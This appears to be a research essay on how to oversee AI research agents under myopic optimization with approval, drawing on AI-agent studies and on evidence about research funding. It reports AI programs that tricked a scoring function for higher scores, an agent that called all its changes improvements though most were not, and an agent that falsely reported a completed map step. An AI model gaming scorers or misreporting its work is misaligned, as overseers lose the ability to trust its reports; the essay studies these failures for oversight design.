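Human review improved the quality of the research but not its importance. Even the improvement in quality is uncertain, because the autonomous scores average papers from three models, while one of them, o1-mini, did nearly all the work on the reviewed papers. When the reviewed papers are compared only with o1-mini's autonomous papers, the gain in quality falls from 0.75 to 0.45. Few people rated the papers, and the models are now old. Some of the researchers also had trouble getting the agents to do exactly what they had in mind, so their ideas may have been better than the papers show.

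Review also takes time. An autonomous project with o1-mini took about an hour and had seven stages. If a person spent ten minutes reviewing each stage, the project would take more than twice as long, even if that person was always available.

A model could review the work faster but might miss its faults. The automated reviewers in *Agent Laboratory* gave the autonomous papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while people gave them 3.8. Accepted papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, average about 5.9, so the automated reviewers would have passed work that people considered far below standard. The AI reviewers used by Kirgis and colleagues were stricter and found many of the same faults as the human experts. But they listed serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important. Since both papers under review deserved rejection, Kirgis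 and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewers would accept good work or reject everything.

The information available to a reviewer may matter more than how carefully it reads. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent repeatedly revise a piece of work whose success depended on simulated users. They varied who decided which changes to keep. The agent described all 54 of its changes as improvements, although 56% of them had no benefit or made things worse. A strong AI judge that could read the work and every change, but couldn't see how the users responded, rejected 38% of the real improvements. Of the changes it accepted, 44% made things worse. These mistaken acceptances disappeared in a task where the work itself contained everything the judge needed.

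The judge in this small pilot was in much the same position as a MONA overseer, although the pilot was not about science. If research overseers made the same errors under run-time approval, they would block more than a third of the useful steps.

### Searches where failure is cheap

Automatic measurement avoids much of this guesswork and can make dead ends almost harmless. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that searches for better algorithms. The user describes the problem and provides a simple starting program and a function that scores programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that in each round, a language model modifies some of the better programs found so far. The system scores the new versions and keeps only the highest-ranked correct ones, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*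 (2026). It also preserves some variety, for instance by evolving separate groups of programs, so that the search doesn't consist entirely of small changes to the current best program.

AlphaEvolve can try an idea without anyone approving it first. Suppose testing a program costs one cent and one candidate in 10,000 is a real improvement. The search would cost about $100 per improvement, so the failures would hardly matter. If each test were a laboratory experiment costing $10,000, the same search would cost $100 million per improvement. An overseer who rejected most of the bad candidates before testing would then make research far more productive, even if they also rejected some of the good ones.

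The Decoder reports that AlphaEvolve is less effective for problems that require real-world experiments. For such problems, Google DeepMind was exploring whether a language model could make a qualitative assessment before a more structured evaluation. That would bring back an overseer's judgment where measurement is expensive.

Automatic scoring also needs supervision. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes programs that tricked the scoring function into giving them higher scores by returning an unexpected type of data. A person reading such a program might spot the trick immediately, but AlphaEvolve's search would keep the program and build on it.

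### Where long projects lose progress

Agents may choose poor directions or fail to keep their gains even when their work is scored automatically. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 756 runs in which seven models worked on 36 long tasks, such as speeding up a program or improving an AI model. Each task had a time limit of 2 to 12 hours and a program that scored the result.

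Li and colleagues scored agents on three abilities. They judged solution framing by how high an agent's best score rises and how soon, execution by how reliably its changes run and produce valid results, and feedback control by whether it keeps its best result and recovers from changes that make things worse. The scales differ, so the differences between models are more informative than the scores themselves.

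The models scored similarly on execution, from 0.880 to 0.967. Their scores varied more on framing, from 0.473 to 0.612, and on feedback control, from 0.772 to 0.928. An overseer who checked only whether each change worked would therefore have found little to correct. Choosing better directions would have helped more, but directions are harder to judge.

The agents' weakest point depended on the task. On programs for graphics processors, they scored only 0.370 for framing but 0.924 for feedback control, because they struggled to find improvements but usually kept the ones they found. When they developed AI models, they scored 0.985 for execution but 0.743 for feedback control, because they easily made changes that ran but often lost their progress. An overseer could prevent some of that loss by restoring the best version so far, which requires no foresight.

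Some of the differences between models came from inconsistency across runs. The gap between the strongest and weakest model was 0.237 when Li and colleagues averaged three runs, but 0.122 when they took the best of the three. A weaker agent could often find a good solution given several attempts, so a laboratory able to repeat projects might gain more from picking the best result than from supervising each attempt closely.

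Agents could also learn from their earlier work. Doing so usually improved their next solution to the same task, but they sometimes carried forward a wrong conclusion or stayed close to a mediocre solution. This is a reason to have another person or model reassess a project periodically, as Station does by having GPT-5.5 write every agent's reflections.

AI judges classed only three of the 252 best solutions as novel. Most of the strongest solutions adapted or combined known techniques, even though the agents were free to try any idea and received an objective score. The tasks may have given them little reason to look for new methods, since an agent could score well by optimizing an existing program.

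### Step scores for trial and error

A PRM for research agents must distinguish a useful mistake from a harmful one. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* found that existing PRMs did this badly in data analysis. For example, an agent that opens an unfamiliar file may guess the name of a column, get an error message and use the message to find the correct name. The PRMs often gave such steps low scores even when the agent went on to reach the right answer.

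They also missed mistakes that produced no error message. In one case, an agent wrote a program to mark a 5.5-kilometer risk zone on a map and reported that it had done so. The program ran without an error message, but the zone did not appear. A PRM that only read the agent's work marked the step as correct.

The researchers built their own model, DataPRM, which can run code to check a step. It gives 1 for a correct step, 0.5 for an error that the agent can still correct, and 0 for an error that it can't recover from. The coating that peeled off would probably get 0.5.

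Each PRM chose among 16 attempts at each problem in one data-analysis set. A math PRM with 72 billion parameters chose a correct answer 29.1% of the time, compared with 38.0% for a majority vote. DataPRM, with 4 billion parameters, reached 40.9%. It still reached 39.8% without the middle score, so more lenient scoring of useful errors explains only a small part of its advantage over the math PRM.

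The middle score matters more for training. The researchers trained an agent with a reward that gave equal weight to the final outcome and the average step score. Suppose the agent reaches the right answer in five steps, one of which is a correctable error. Its reward is 0.95, but would be 0.90 if the error scored 0 instead of 0.5. The error still lowers the reward slightly, but the agent will learn to risk such errors if doing so raises the chance of a right answer enough. A myopic agent rewarded only with these step scores would always prefer a safe step worth 1 to a risky one that might earn only 0.5.

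Even penalties for obvious mistakes can reduce performance. *KnowCoder-A1* (2025) describes an agent that answers questions by querying a large database of facts. Its developers tried adding penalties to outcome training, deducting 0.2 from the agent's reward each time it referred to a type of information it hadn't seen in the database or sent a query that took too long, up to a total of 0.5. The agent's final performance fell, whether the penalties applied throughout training or only in the second stage. The developers suspect the penalties discouraged it from exploring paths that would eventually have led to the right answer. Unlike many research results, however, the agent's answers were easy to verify.

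### Training an agent one step at a time

The closest thing to a direct comparison of training methods favored training on single actions over training on whole attempts. In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to improve machine-learning programs. One version learned from whole attempts. The other started from situations that a more capable agent had already reached, took a single action, and was rewarded only for the immediate result. Edits earned a reward in proportion to how much they improved the program's score, errors earned −1, and valid actions that changed nothing, such as reading a file, earned 0.

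Liu and colleagues then measured how much each version improved the starting programs, on average over eight attempts:

| Training | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 18.0% | 15.9% |
| Whole attempts | 10.7% | 2.9% |
| One step at a time, without first imitating varied examples | −0.7% | −6.2% |

One-step training had a large practical advantage because it was faster. A machine-learning experiment can take minutes or hours, and an agent trained on whole projects has to finish a series of experiments before it gets any feedback. The one-step agent could practice the late stages of a project without first working through the early ones. One-step training may therefore increase productivity when developers have a limited budget, even if training on whole projects would eventually produce a better agent.

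The size of the advantage is uncertain. Both versions had only 39 rounds of training, so the version that learned from whole attempts might have caught up with more training. It also had to reach situations on its own, while the one-step version started from situations that a more capable agent had found. Two of the ten new tasks account for almost four-fifths of the one-step version's average gain.

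Much of the agent's willingness to explore seems to have come from imitation (last row of the table). Before reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues had the model imitate 10,000 attempts by another agent, which they had given a wide range of ideas. Without this imitation, one-step training produced an agent that made the programs worse. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' point about learning to plan by imitation.

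*ML-Agent* tests myopic optimization without the approval part of MONA, so an edit that immediately lowered the score counted against the agent even if it made a larger improvement possible later.

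## How well supervisors predict which research will pay off

An overseer could still approve an edit like that if they foresaw the later improvement. Researchers have begun to measure this kind of foresight in people and AI models. Both often do little better than chance when judging research that nobody has carried out yet. Models do much better when they can run an experiment and see the result before choosing the next one.

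### Choosing between proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals answering 45 questions, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. For each question, four of the researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

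The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researcher's favorite 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. No other model did clearly better than chance, but there were so few pairs that each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

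The 77% applies only to clear cases. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time across judgments of all confidence levels, which is close to chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% among strongly confident judgments. An overseer who has to score every step can't skip the ones they feel unsure about.

In 17% of cases, the disagreement was easy to fix because one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, the two researchers had different expectations about facts that only an experiment could settle, such as how widely a technique would work. Averaging two researchers' scores didn't raise agreement, but letting them talk did. Overseers would therefore probably make better approval decisions by discussing difficult steps with a colleague than by just collecting a second score.

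The models made their own mistake of focusing on how well a proposal answered its question, even though they had seen the researchers' instructions, which warned against this. Fable 5 judged 69% of the pairs correctly when the proposals answered different questions. On the 18 pairs that shared a question, it was right 31% of the time with the question visible and 47% with it hidden. A research overseer with the same habit would favor steps that stick closely to the original brief, even when the project had shown that the brief was wrong.

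Nobody carried out these proposals, so the test measures agreement with experts. A model that disagreed with the experts might have been right about which project would succeed.

### Predicting which idea works

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested experts' predictions against real results. They collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Twenty-five experts in natural language processing judged 45 pairs, with five experts on each pair. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time. Even counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, accuracy reached only 60.0%.

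Standard models also did no better than guessing. Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. This system judged 64.4% of the experts' pairs correctly, and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. It also got 21 of 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas right (63.6%). Guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the system's advantage on unpublished ideas is plausible but uncertain.

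The comparison put the experts at a disadvantage, because they spent only about nine minutes on each judgment and the pairs came from a deliberately difficult part of the test set. An overseer who spent a week on a proposal might do better.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained in a similar way match or beat the largest general models, and suggests using them to reward research agents. A forecaster like this could provide the approval in MONA. But the successful version of Wen and colleagues' system predicted the winner without giving reasons, and accuracy fell to 48% when they trained it to reason first. An overseer who relied on the successful version would have no explanation to check, and could fail to notice that a favorable forecast depended on a hack.

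### Ratings before and after the work

A reviewer's opinion of an idea can change a great deal once somebody has tried it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying them out and wrote short papers on the results. People had come up with 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the other 24. Reviewers who didn't know which were which scored the finished projects. Si and colleagues compared these scores with those from an earlier review of the ideas alone:

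| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The reviewers had overrated the AI's ideas on every measure. Once the work was done, these ideas scored slightly below the human ones, although with only 43 projects that difference could be chance. But the AI ideas' scores fell too much and too consistently for chance to be a likely explanation.

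Average scores for human ideas stayed steady, but scores before and after the work were mostly only weakly correlated. Reviewers could therefore be right about human ideas as a group while misjudging which would turn out well. For AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative.

A funder who overrates a few proposals wastes some money and can learn from the results. Overrating is more serious in myopic training, because an agent rewarded with reviewers' initial scores would learn to produce more of the kinds of ideas they overrate. Its reward would not fall when those ideas later turned out worse than expected.

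### Choosing the next step

In MONA, the overseer usually judges a step within a project whose history they can read. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, tested this kind of judgment on 502 decisions from recorded runs of AI agents, 390 in software engineering and 112 in AI research. In some cases, two attempts at the same task took different directions and only one succeeded. In others, an agent abandoned one direction and finished the task by another. A model read the record up to the decision and chose between the two directions.

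Models often pick whichever option comes first, so Pan and colleagues asked each question in both orders and gave credit only if the model answered correctly both times. Random guessing would score 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 59.7%.

The 14 models averaged 62.3% accuracy when the record already contained a decisive fact, but only 21.0%, slightly worse than guessing, when the deciding evidence emerged through further work. A myopic agent most needs approval for the second kind of decision, because neither the record nor the immediate result shows which direction is better.

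Pan and colleagues varied how long two models reasoned and found that accuracy hardly changed, although both models reasoned longest about the decisions that depended on later work. The models seem to have detected the difficult cases but lacked the information to resolve them. An overseer might therefore gain more from asking for a small test than from studying the same record for another day.

These decisions were harder than ordinary steps, so supervisors probably do better on routine work. Each decision came from a point where attempts had diverged or an agent had gone wrong, and Pan and colleagues removed those that every judge could get right from the wording alone.

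Imperfect judgment was still useful. Pan and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to imitate the reasoning of a copy of itself that had been told which direction was better. Its accuracy on new engineering tasks rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. Its advice then raised an agent's success rate on 41 programming tasks from 14.6% to 33.7%. Advice that was always correct raised the rate to 39.0%, so the model's imperfect advice produced almost four-fifths of the possible gain. But Pan and colleagues had found the important decisions by studying earlier runs at the same tasks, and a supervisor of original research wouldn't know in advance where those decisions would come.

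### Learning from each result

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, got much better results from AI models by letting them learn as they went. Their eight open-ended AI research tasks included selecting training data and modeling human preferences. In each task, the model describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent runs it and reports the score. The model then designs the next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours on one graphics processor or 120 hours have passed. Because the coding agent is always the same, the test mainly measures how well the model chooses and interprets experiments.

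Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that baseline. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours to match a result that took the expert all 40 hours. Results varied widely between tasks, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

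Claude Opus 5 matched the researchers' preferences only 51% of the time in the test on safety proposals, yet it was 1.12 times as efficient as the best experts on four of Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks. Newer models therefore don't fully explain the contrast between the two tests. The test on safety proposals judged success by expert opinion, while Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks used a measured score. Mistakes also matter less in Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, because a model running experiments can discard a bad idea and try another, while a model comparing proposals gets one guess. If one idea in four works, ten independent tries have a 94% chance of producing at least one success.

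Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how well models forecast results, separately from how well they choose experiments. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the results of earlier ones from the same attempt. The models' error was about halfway between that of a naive forecaster, who repeats the last score, and that of an ideal one, who would still make some errors because the results vary randomly. The models could run an efficient series of experiments even though they couldn't predict each result very accurately.

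Clear feedback seems to matter a lot. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four tasks, Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts' level. The experts had been able to see the score, so the 0.54 figure understates how the model would compare with them under equal conditions. With only four tasks, the fall could also be due to chance.

An overseer who sees the result of each short experiment before judging the next has some of the same advantage. The overseer has much less evidence when approving the direction of a new project, or an experiment that takes a year. An AI overseer could sometimes run a quick trial before approving, since an average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. The trial would improve the forecast, but approval would then depend partly on results, which MONA is designed to limit.

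Jaffe and Sherburn also gave every model a fixed problem, but *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) asked 19 models to choose their own questions about American politics and design studies to answer them. Graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of published papers by the political scientist Jim Snyder. They usually preferred the designs of models released in 2026 to Snyder's, but found the models' questions less valuable. However, the human graders did not consistently agree on how good the questions were. Approval of a question may therefore depend mostly on who the overseer is, and approval of a method less so.

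### Random errors and shared preferences

An overseer who is often wrong can still train a good agent if the errors are random. Suppose each score for a certain kind of experiment is typically off by 2 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Over 100 such experiments, the average score will typically be off by only 0.2. But if the overseer always deducts 1 point for an unfamiliar method, the average will still be 1 point too low after 100 experiments. The agent will also propose fewer experiments that use unfamiliar methods, so the overseer will see fewer results that could reveal the mistake.

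When a kind of decision recurs in training, random errors average out, so a small constant preference can do more harm than large random errors. This averaging doesn't help with decisions that come up only once, or with run-time approval, where a random error can block a good experiment immediately.

Much of the experts' error in Wen and colleagues' study looks random. Individual experts agreed with the majority of their five-person group 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if every member had chosen by coin toss. But the experts shared at least one weakness, often preferring a mathematically complex idea to a simpler one that worked better. An agent trained on their approval might learn to add unnecessary mathematics.

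### Do reviewers mark down new ideas?

A grant competition at a leading research university provides evidence of a bias against novelty. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, producing 2,130 pairings. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, and also to proposals close to their own expertise. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the novel proposals simply went to harsher reviewers. But the experiment can't show how many of the novel proposals would have succeeded, so some of the low scores may have been deserved.

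The safety researchers recruited by Baig and colleagues, by contrast, tended to prefer whichever proposal in a pair AI models rated as more novel, with correlations from 0.36 to 0.51. They also tended to prefer proposals that the models rated as harder to complete. People may be bolder when judging short proposals for a study than when awarding grants, because they won't have to explain a failure afterwards.

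An overseer who favors novelty may still fail to recognize a discovery. Reviewers in Si and colleagues' study thought the AI's ideas were more novel than the human ones until they saw the finished projects. An overseer who made the same mistake would approve a lot of unusual work, much of it poor.

AI overseers seem to neglect novelty more than they penalize it. In the five models that Baig and colleagues examined, preferences correlated only weakly with the models' own ratings of novelty (−0.22 to 0.12). *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites similar findings that AI reviewers of papers concentrate on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than experts do. Such an overseer wouldn't reject a sound experiment for being unfamiliar, but might give it no extra credit for the new work it could make possible.

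The material an overseer reads can also bias predictions. Before Wen and colleagues' system was trained on past outcomes, it favored older ideas when given only the abstracts of related papers, and it was right 38.8% of the time. Summaries of the full papers reduced this bias and raised accuracy to 53.0%. Established methods have more published evidence in their favor, so a brief summary of the literature may make them look better than they are.

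These tests provide little evidence about radical discoveries. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI-designed solutions, about 1,600 experiments from the most efficient attempts, and the experts' final solutions. It found no wholly new component in any of them. Opus 5.5's advantage therefore came from adjusting, combining and modifying known methods, which an overseer would probably find easier to approve.

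Experts can also share a mistaken expectation about the answer to a problem. In 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, the study of arrangements of points, lines and other shapes. An overseer who believed the conjecture would gladly have approved an attempt to prove it, but might have refused an attempt to disprove it, expecting the attempt to fail.

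This illustration doesn't test approval decisions, and a famous surprise is weak evidence of how often experts are wrong. A mistaken expectation also wouldn't have to block the work. An overseer who was 90% sure that the conjecture was true could still have approved a modest attempt to disprove it, because even a small chance of settling such an important problem would be very valuable.

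## Evidence from human research funding

In 1980, reviewers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main agency for medical research, considered a grant application from the geneticist Mario Capecchi that covered three projects. They liked two of them but thought the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. They funded the grant but strongly advised him to drop that project. Capecchi put almost all his effort into it anyway. By 1984 he had good evidence that the method worked, and the reviewers renewed his grant with the comment "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice". He shared a Nobel Prize in 2007.

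Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tell Capecchi's story but suspect that it is unusual. Nobody knows how many scientists ignored similar advice and failed. But Capecchi could pursue his risky project only because the reviewers had no say over his experiments between grant decisions. If he had needed their approval for each experiment, they would probably have stopped him. An agent trained on their approval would have learned not to propose the project.

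### Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

To find out whether freedom of this kind matters in general, Azoulay and colleagues compared scientists on ordinary NIH grants with investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research organization that encourages its scientists to take risks. The two funders differ in several ways:

| | NIH grant | Hughes appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Usual length | Three years | Five years |
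| First review | Like any other | Lenient |
| If not renewed | Funding stops | Two more years of reduced support |
| Feedback | Some, at renewal | Detailed, from leading scientists |
| What the money is for | A particular project | The scientist's work in general |

The first review does seem to be lenient. About 15% of the investigators lost their appointment at the first review, compared with 28% of the remaining ones at the second. A scientist's output over the previous term predicted the outcome of the second review but not the first. Hughes also asks investigators to submit only their five best papers. They publish about 29 in five years on average, so the other two dozen need not count against them, even if they are disappointing.

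The study compared 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still needed grants, mainly from the NIH, to run their labs. The Hughes scientists were already somewhat more successful before their appointment, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Azoulay and colleagues therefore estimated each scientist's chance of a Hughes appointment from characteristics such as gender, type of laboratory, NIH funding and earlier highly cited papers. They excluded 49 scientists who had no good counterpart in the other group, and gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled Hughes investigators. Then they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

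| Papers published | Estimated effect of a Hughes appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Most-cited 25% in the field | +31% |
| Most-cited 5% | +55% |
| Most-cited 1% | +97% |

The effect was largest for the most influential papers, as one would expect if the program encouraged bolder research. But the size of the effect is uncertain. The standard error for the top 1% implies a range of roughly 23% to 215%, and a simpler before-and-after comparison gives an increase of only 44%.

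The Hughes scientists also failed more often than the prizewinners. They published about a third more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work, and about a third more that were cited more than their previous best. The extra failures matter because selecting better scientists would not obviously produce them.

Their research also changed direction somewhat. The keywords on their papers before and after the appointment overlapped about 10% less than the prizewinners' did. Their topics became newer relative to the field, but by only about seven months, and the average keyword was about 23 years old. A wider range of journals cited their work.

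For three years after the appointments, the two groups published highly cited papers at about the same rate, and the Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years. A funder who had compared them at the end of a normal NIH grant would have concluded that the extra freedom made no difference. If research agents behaved similarly, a developer who ran too short a trial could easily miss the productivity lost to a short horizon.

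### What else differed

The Hughes scientists had more money than the NIH-funded scientists and published no more papers per dollar, so some of their additional output may reflect larger budgets. Azoulay and colleagues reply that the change in topics is harder to explain by budget size.

The selection committee may also have been good at spotting people who would have branched out without Hughes. Matching scientists on their past record can't rule this out. Talented students with a taste for risk may have preferred Hughes laboratories. Prestige could have attracted citations, although earlier work by Azoulay and others suggests that this effect is small.

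The comparison group also matters. MIT News reported in December 2009 that an early draft also included 92 scientists with MERIT grants, which the NIH awards to especially promising projects. The Hughes scientists published about as many papers in the top 5% as the MERIT group, but 50% more in the top 1%.

Even if the whole effect is real, it reflects a combination of longer funding, leniency, freedom to change projects and better feedback. Azoulay and colleagues couldn't separate these, so the doubling of top papers is not an estimate of the harm done by frequent review. Both funders decide whether to continue based on what a scientist has achieved, and neither approves individual steps. Hughes waits longer and is more lenient. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the effect of waiting longer to judge results than about the effect of supervising each step.

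### How the NIH treats risky work

In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined 103,164 NIH funding periods between 1980 and 2015 to see whether scientists who took more risks were less likely to have their grants renewed. They used the papers from each period to measure risk in four ways, and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth. The average renewal rate was 45%.

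| Sign of risk | Difference in renewal rate, riskiest and safest tenths |
|---|---|
| A wide gap between the most and least cited papers | −9.5 percentage points |
| Later research cites a paper but not the work it built on | −11.1 |
| The scientist combines topics that are new to them | −6.9 |
| The scientist combines topics that others in the field don't | −4.0 |

These figures adjust for differences in age, past citations, funding and institution, but they are still associations. Azoulay and Greenblatt couldn't see rejected applications or grants that produced no papers, so they may have missed both the boldest proposals and the worst failures. They also had to assume that risky projects stayed risky after renewal.

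Grants whose papers used recently invented combinations of topics were more likely to be renewed, and this advantage was about as large as the disadvantage for risky grants. Boudreau and colleagues, by contrast, found that grant reviewers penalized novelty. But their reviewers were judging plans, while the NIH reviewers could also see several years of results. A new idea may look much less risky once it has produced some papers.

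Prior approval didn't protect scientists from the penalty. Some had said in their original NIH application that they would move into a new area, and the reviewers had funded them. The penalty to their chances of renewal was about as large as for scientists who moved without having proposed it. Under MONA, by contrast, disappointing results don't lower the score for an approved step, so the NIH penalty is closer to what an agent would face under outcome supervision with a deadline of a few years.

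Some penalty may be sensible, since a failed project can also be a sign of a bad idea. Azoulay and Greenblatt give reasons to think the NIH's penalty is too large. Reviewers should be most tolerant when they know least about a project's potential, but by two of the four measures the penalty was larger in more novel areas. It also tended to be larger for new investigators. When risky grants did win renewal, patents cited their later papers more often than papers from safer grants, which suggests that the risky grants had to clear a higher bar.

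The patent evidence is weaker than it looks. Risky projects vary more in quality, so those that meet a standard could be better on average even if every project were held to the same one. For one of the four measures, the relationship also reversed once the analysis accounted for earlier publications.

### Why early failure should be cheap

The Hughes study grew out of a theory in Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011). Manso asks how an employer should pay someone who can use a familiar method, try a new one or do no work, when the employer can't observe which they have chosen. The best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates early failure, and may even reward it, while paying well for later success.

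An example with invented numbers shows why. A scientist has two rounds of work. The familiar method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 36% chance of being one that always works, and otherwise it never does. Using the familiar method twice produces 1 success on average. Trying the new method first, and going back if it fails, produces 1.04, so exploring is slightly better. Whether the scientist benefits from exploring depends on the contract:

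| Contract | Expected pay, familiar method | Expected pay, new method first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every success | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 1 for every success, but dismissal after an early failure | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 1 for every success, but no change of method allowed | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 1 for success in the second round only | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The threat of dismissal makes the familiar method more attractive, because a scientist who tries a new method and fails may lose the chance to return to the familiar one. Requiring the scientist to stick to one method has the same effect. Azoulay and colleagues prove a version of this result to explain why Hughes funds people instead of projects. Paying only for late success encourages exploration most, because the new method's poor odds in the first round no longer matter. An early failure may even deserve a reward, since it is more likely to have come from the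 new method.

A fixed salary would also remove the penalty for failure, but unlike late rewards, it would give the scientist no reason to work hard. Manso adds that the employer must promise job security in advance, and should give timely feedback so that the scientist doesn't waste effort on a hopeless idea.

A myopic agent rewarded only for immediate success would never try the new method, or the speculative direction in the ten-step project, unless the overseer's approval made up for the lower chance of immediate success.

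### A lemonade stand in the laboratory

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory on people running a simulated lemonade stand. In each of 20 rounds, the player chose a location, a price, a color and how much sugar and lemon to use, then saw the profit and a hint from customers. A letter from the previous manager described a recipe that worked well in the business district. The best location was the school, but a player who moved there had to change most of the recipe before earning more.

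The researchers assigned players at random to different contracts, including two in which the game ended after ten rounds for anyone whose early profits were too low:

| Contract | Rounds spent away from the business district, first half | Players at the school at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of the profits from the last ten rounds | 82% | 80% |
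| The same, with dismissal for low early profits | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with dismissal and a severance payment | 59% | 65% |

Players who kept only their late profits explored most and were twice as likely to end up at the school as those who shared in profits throughout. They also earned more for the business, averaging a profit of 111 per round compared with 96. As with the Hughes scientists, the advantage appeared late, with average profits under the first three contracts similar for ten rounds before diverging.

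Players on a fixed wage explored too, but less carefully. Only 55% of them kept good records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those paid for late profits.

The threat of dismissal removed most of the benefit of the late-profit contract, even though players could easily have avoided dismissal by staying in the business district. A severance payment seems to have restored some of that benefit. However, the last column leaves out the players who were dismissed, 18% of one group and 27% of the other. When Ederer and Manso included every player, using their locations after ten rounds, the benefit of the payment could have been due to chance.

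Players on every contract saw their profits after each round, and this information didn't stop them from exploring unless they were also paid frequently. An overseer could therefore comment on each of an agent's steps without scoring it, and the agent could use the comments to improve a result that somebody scores later.

The experiment took about an hour and was designed so that exploring would lead to better results. In a game where the manager's recipe was already the best, the same contract would have wasted ten rounds. Huang (2025) registered a repeat of the study, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The repeat was still under way in March 2026.

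### The case for stopping early

The lemonade experiment left out a disadvantage of tolerating failure for the funder. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, point out that a funder who promises to continue gives up the option of stopping when early results are bad. That option is most valuable for the most radical projects, because they are the most likely to fail.

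Suppose that a first test of an idea costs $1 million and developing it costs another $9 million. An idea that fails the test is worthless. The numbers are again invented:

| | Radical idea | Safer idea |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing the test | 10% | 80% |
| Value if it passes | $30 million | $15 million |
| Expected profit if the funder can stop | $1.1 million | $3.8 million |
| Expected profit if the funder must continue | −$7 million | $2 million |

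A funder who can stop funding a project will back both ideas, while one who has promised to continue funding it can afford only the safer one. With $100 million, the first funder could test about 53 radical ideas and expect five to succeed. The second could pay for ten radical ideas and expect one to succeed.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that a policy of tolerating failure can reduce radical innovation, even though it makes each innovator bolder. Innovators will give up a larger share of their company to get a tolerant investor, but a radical project isn't worth enough for its innovator to afford one. If every investor competes by promising tolerance, nobody may be left to fund the most radical ideas.

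This doesn't contradict the Hughes results, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf say the same of such findings. The Hughes study measured what scientists did once they had the money, while Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf are concerned with who gets it. Hughes looks for scientists who already run a laboratory and have published at least one major paper, as a funder should if it can't easily back out. Offering the same terms to thousands of unproven scientists might be a bad idea, and Azoulay and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to such scientists.

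The evidence for this side is weaker. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf present a mathematical model and cite two early empirical papers that support it. They also note that venture capitalists, who fund some very radical companies, keep strong powers to shut them down. About half of the venture-backed companies in one sample ended up worth nothing to their investors.

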